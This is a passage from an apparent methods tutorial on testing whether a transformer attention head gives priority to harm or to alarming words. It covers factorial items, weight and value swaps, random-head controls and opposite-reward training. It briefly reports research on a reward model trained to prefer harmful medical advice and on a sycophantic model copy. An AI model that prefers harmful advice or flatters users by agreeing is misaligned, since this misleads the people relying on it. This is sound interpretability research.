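Each mean covers many items of the same kind, with other people and other alarming words. An item has several tokens, so the researchers combine their attention scores s_j into one:

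S = ln Σ_j e^(s_j)

The softmax gives the whole item a weight proportional to Σ_j e^(s_j), where s_j is the score of the item's j-th token. S is the log of this sum. If S rises by d and the scores in the rest of the prompt stay the same, the item's odds (its weight divided by the weight on everything else) are multiplied by e^d. The items must have the same number of tokens, because extra tokens alone would raise S.

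The effect of each factor is the average difference it makes:

harm: [(3.0 − 2.8) + (2.1 − 1.9)] / 2 = 0.2

wording: [(3.0 − 2.1) + (2.8 − 1.9)] / 2 = 0.9

Harm multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or 1.22, and alarming wording by e^0.9, or 2.46. If a plainly worded item about a living foreman gets 20 per cent of the head's attention, changing the item to report his death would raise the share to 23 per cent, while adding an alarming word instead would raise it to 38 per cent. A team that compared only the first and last rows would find a difference of 1.1, which triples the odds, and might attribute all of it to harm.

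The averages can hide how harm and wording combine. Here harm adds 0.2 under both wordings. If it added 0.4 to alarming items and nothing to plain ones, the average would still be 0.2, but the head would respond to harm only when the wording was also alarming. The number of items also matters. With 100 unrelated items of each kind, and scores that typically vary by 1 from item to item, each effect has a standard error of 0.1, so an effect of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. Using the same people and sites in all four versions would reduce the noise.

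The word "dead" could itself still be a cue. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses negation to solve a similar problem. Its model reads reports that support one of two states. Both "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" support "open", and each word appears equally often in support of either state. Similarly, half of the items about harm could read "the foreman is not alive", and half of the others "the foreman is not dead". A head that responds only to the word "dead" would then show no effect of harm.

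The design separates only the factors that the researchers vary independently. For example, death is permanent as well as harmful, so a head that responds to permanent changes would look like one that responds to harm until someone added items about permanent changes that harm no one, such as the demolition of a shed. Breaking the score into feature pairs could suggest which factors to add.

### Step 3: Swap the weights, then the value vectors

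The scores describe where the head looks but not whether this matters to the answer. Estimates based on reading a model's activity can also mislead. In the two reward models that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, estimates of how much each component contributed did not predict how much the output depended on it. (A reward model scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores.)

The researchers therefore take two items that differ only in the harm, "Monday news from the site: the foreman is dead" and the same sentence with "alive". The model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.75 for the dead foreman and 0.35 for the living one, a gap of 0.40. They run the model on the "alive" item twice more. In one run, they replace the head's attention weights with those from the "dead" item. In the other, they keep its original weights and replace its value vectors with those from the "dead"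 item.

| Item the model reads | Attention weights from | Value vectors from | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "alive" | "alive" | "alive" | 0.35 |
| "alive" | "dead" | "alive" | 0.39 |
| "alive" | "alive" | "dead" | 0.65 |
| "dead" | "dead" | "dead" | 0.75 |

Swapping the weights closes 0.04 of the gap, and swapping the value vectors closes 0.30. The head's contribution lies mostly in what it copies.

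The two parts need not add up to the full gap. If a_j and v_j are the weights and value vectors on the "alive" item, and a′_j and v′_j are those on the "dead" item, the difference between the head's two outputs is

Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) v_j + Σ_j a_j (v′_j − v_j) + Σ_j (a′_j − a_j)(v′_j − v_j).

Swapping the weights produces the first sum, and swapping the value vectors produces the second. The third appears only when the researchers swap both. The missing 0.06 could come from this third sum or from other components of the model, and replacing the head's whole output would help show which.

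Harm raised the score by only 0.2, so the two sets of weights were nearly the same and swapping them could have little effect. The researchers would have to repeat both swaps between a "Shock" item and a "Monday" item to find out whether the extra weight the head gives to alarming words affects the answer.

The two parts need separate tests because heads that attend to the same word can have opposite effects on the output. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines how GPT-2 small responds to a statement that contradicts a fact it has learned. Several heads make the model more likely to repeat the false word and two make it less likely, but all of them attend mainly to that word. Ablating the two opposing heads cut the model's recall of the true fact from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Judging by their attention maps alone, these two heads would have seemed to support the false word.

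In other cases the weights do decide the answer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tests models that run the same layers several times, using prompts that contain links between letters. In the first prompt, A leads to B and C leads to E, and the model starts at A, so the right answer is B. In the second, it starts at C, which leads to D. Replacing the first prompt's attention weights with those from the second should make the model look up C in the first prompt and answer E. Two models did so in 77.8 and 71.1 per cent of cases. Replacing the whole attention output should make them answer D, which they did in 80.9 and 93.8 per cent of cases.

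If the weights matter, a further swap can show whether the difference comes from the query or the keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that read images, recalculated one head's scores using its own query and the keys from another image. The study did not overwrite the stored keys because four heads share each set, and overwriting them would also have changed what the other three read.

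### Step 4: Compare with other heads and with a known case

To judge whether shifts of 0.04 and 0.30 are large, the researchers repeat the swaps with 20 random heads from the same layer. Swapping these heads' weights changes the probability by up to 0.05, and swapping their value vectors changes it by up to 0.06. The 0.30 shift is much larger than either, but the 0.04 shift is within the range for random heads.

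Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Pythia-410M, a small model that had to judge which of two states had more reports supporting it. Ablating eight selected heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

Random sets used for comparison can accidentally include the component under study. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention weights in six middle layers between an earlier and a later version of the same model. This moved each version's response to hints 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's. But in Tulu-3, swapping some random sets of layers moved it just as far, so the result failed the rule they had set. They then noticed that these sets all included layer 17, which contains an important head for following hints. In a new round that excluded this layer and the other relevant ones,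 all 20 random sets moved the response less than 30 per cent of the way. The new round mattered because they had found the explanation only after seeing the first results.

The team should also measure the effect on new items, as Liga and colleagues did after choosing their heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* searches 1,152 heads. In a search that large, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would typically make the best head show an effect of 0.06 to 0.07, even if no head had a real effect.

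A negative result needs a different control, a case in which the swap is known to work. For example, the prompt could say "Anna has the key and Ben has the map" and then ask who has the key or who has the map. In a head already known to fetch the right name, replacing the attention weights for the map question with those from the key question should move the answer from Ben towards Anna. If it doesn't, the swap may be faulty, and the 0.04 can't be used as evidence about harm. Gupta and colleagues included such a control when they copied parameters between models. Copying a base model's parameters for the hint-following heads into its chat version barely changed how often the chat version followed hints. Copying a fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model did change the base model's behaviour, which showed that the method could produce an effect.

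The researchers should also ask the model whether anyone was hurt in each item. If the model misreads "not alive", low scores for those items don't show that the head doesn't respond to harm.

### Step 5: Train two copies with opposite rewards

Even if researchers carefully design their tests on a finished model, a head could pass all of them by following a pattern in the training text that the researchers overlooked.

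A training experiment can rule this out. The researchers take two copies of one model and several thousand pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair leads with the injured person and the other with the cost. They train one copy to prefer the summaries that lead with the person and the other copy to prefer those that lead with the cost. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

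Both copies process the same words, equally often and in the same order, so every frequency, position and association in the text is the same for both, including those nobody has measured. If the researchers also use the same starting parameters and random choices in training for both copies, any difference between the copies' attention scores must come from the reward.

They now repeat the four-item comparison on each copy. Let h₀ be the effect of harm on the score before training, and h₊ and h₋ its effect after the person-first and cost-first rewards. If the reward changes the effect by r in one copy and by −r in the other, while training as such changes it by t in both, then

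r = (h₊ − h₋) / 2 and t = (h₊ + h₋) / 2 − h₀.

| Copy | Effect of harm on the score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 |
| Person-first summaries rewarded | 0.9 |
| Cost-first summaries rewarded | −0.3 |

Here r is 0.6 and t is 0.1, so most of the change follows the reward.

The assumption of equal and opposite changes holds exactly only in simple cases. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proves it for one such case, a reward model with a single transformer block. Each training step adds a multiple of v dᵀ to a matrix, where v is fixed and d is the difference between the model's activity on the preferred and the rejected response. Reversing the labels turns d into −d, which reverses every step and therefore the whole learned change in the reward margin. In a full model, each correction to an attention score depends on the current weights, so the changes in the two copies are no longer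 equal and opposite after the first step. The difference between h₊ and h₋ remains informative, but the division into r and t becomes approximate.

Training a third copy on random labels gives a direct estimate of what training does without a consistent preference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the same 5,000 preference pairs with standard, reversed and shuffled labels, though it studied introspection rather than attention. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows how a comparison without a control can mislead. One copy of a reward model was trained to prefer harmful medical advice, and another to prefer the politer of two sound answers. In both copies, the angle between the internal representations of harmful and sound advice shrank from nearly 30 degrees to about 4. But on new pairs, the first copy preferred the harmful answer 87.6 per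 cent of the time, and the second only 9.5 per cent. Without the second copy, the smaller angle could have been mistaken for evidence of a harmful preference.

Opposite rewards don't show which property of the summaries the head learned to follow. If the person-first summaries also contain more alarming words, the head may learn to attend to those words. The training pairs therefore need the same balance of harm and wording as the test items. The researchers should also check what each copy writes. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning could improve a measure of attention without preserving the behaviour the measure was meant to track.

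### How close anyone has come

Published experiments include most parts of this procedure, but none of those described here trains language models on the same texts with opposite rewards and compares their attention scores.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated driving agents with the same architecture, training data and random seed but different rewards. An agent penalised only for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights gave 7.1 per cent of its attention to the planned route. An agent also rewarded for following the route gave it 33.5 per cent. The third agent kept all these rewards and penalties but had an added penalty for near-collisions and terms for speed and comfort, and it gave the route 16.4 per cent. The agents' attention therefore depended on their whole set of rewards. But each set added to the previous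 one, so the study did not compare opposite rewards, and it had only one agent for each set. The agents also drove differently and so encountered different situations, and the 7.1 per cent comes from only three scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the others.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained 50 agents on each of several versions of the video game Pong. Two versions had a second ball, but only one rewarded agents for hitting it. The agents' attention profiles differed almost completely between these two versions (0.97, where 1 is complete separation). Even without a reward, agents gave the second ball some attention and sometimes played it. Beylier and colleagues measured saliency, an estimate of how much each part of the image influences the output, rather than attention weights.

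*LocusRL* (2026) offers a closer test of the reward's effect. It reversed the sign of one reward for agents in a competitive game, with matched starting parameters. Performance fell severely in all three training runs, but the study compared wins, not attention.

A related experiment that takes fewer resources changes the rewards inside a prompt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes prompts for Qwen3-32B that contain five earlier answers, each randomly labelled with a reward of 1 or 10. Answers labelled 10 received significantly more attention in 249 heads, and answers labelled 1 did in 348 heads. Because the labels were random, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. But the heads may be responding only to the numbers, and the model learned whatever rule they follow before the experiment.

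Unlike these comparisons, the attention swap by Gupta and colleagues involved a later version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it shows that most of the change in that version's response to hints came through attention. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded verifiably correct answers, and no copy of the model received the opposite reward.

Even a perfect result from opposite rewards would show only that attention scores can take on a value when researchers train for it, not that the scores of a given model have done so. A chatbot's developers may never have rewarded anything similar, or their training may have changed its value vectors instead. For the same reason, a failure to find different scores wouldn't show that scores can't take on a value. Researchers could test this more strictly by freezing everything except the query and key matrices, so that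 the reward could affect the output only through attention scores. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses a milder restriction. It freezes the input embeddings and output layers in two copies of a small model, one of which is sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), so the difference between the copies must lie somewhere between those frozen parts.

### What each result would license

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
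|---|---|
| Wording changes the scores and harm hardly does | The head favours alarming words, not harm |
| Harm hardly changes the scores, but swapping value vectors changes the answer far more than in random heads | The head passes on information about harm without giving it priority |
| Harm changes the scores under every wording, but swapping weights does no more than in random heads | The scores follow harm, but there is no evidence that the answer depends on this |
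| Harm changes the scores under every wording, and swapping weights changes the answer far more than in random heads | The head gives harm extra weight, and this affects the answer |
| The scores of the two trained copies move apart with the reward | Scores in this kind of model can take on a rewarded preference |
| The scores of both copies move together | Training changed the scores, but there is no evidence that the reward did |
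| The swap fails in the known case | None until the researchers repair the method |

The invented head fits the first two rows. It mostly attends to alarming words and passes on whether the foreman died, so the claim that it gives priority to harm is wrong. The training experiment also puts it in the fifth row, so a reward could have given it that priority, although the original model shows almost no sign of it. If the head had fitted the fourth row instead, the team could have claimed sensitivity to harm. To claim that the model judges harm to matter, it would also need items that change the reasons, like the safety-drill correction to the scaffolding report.
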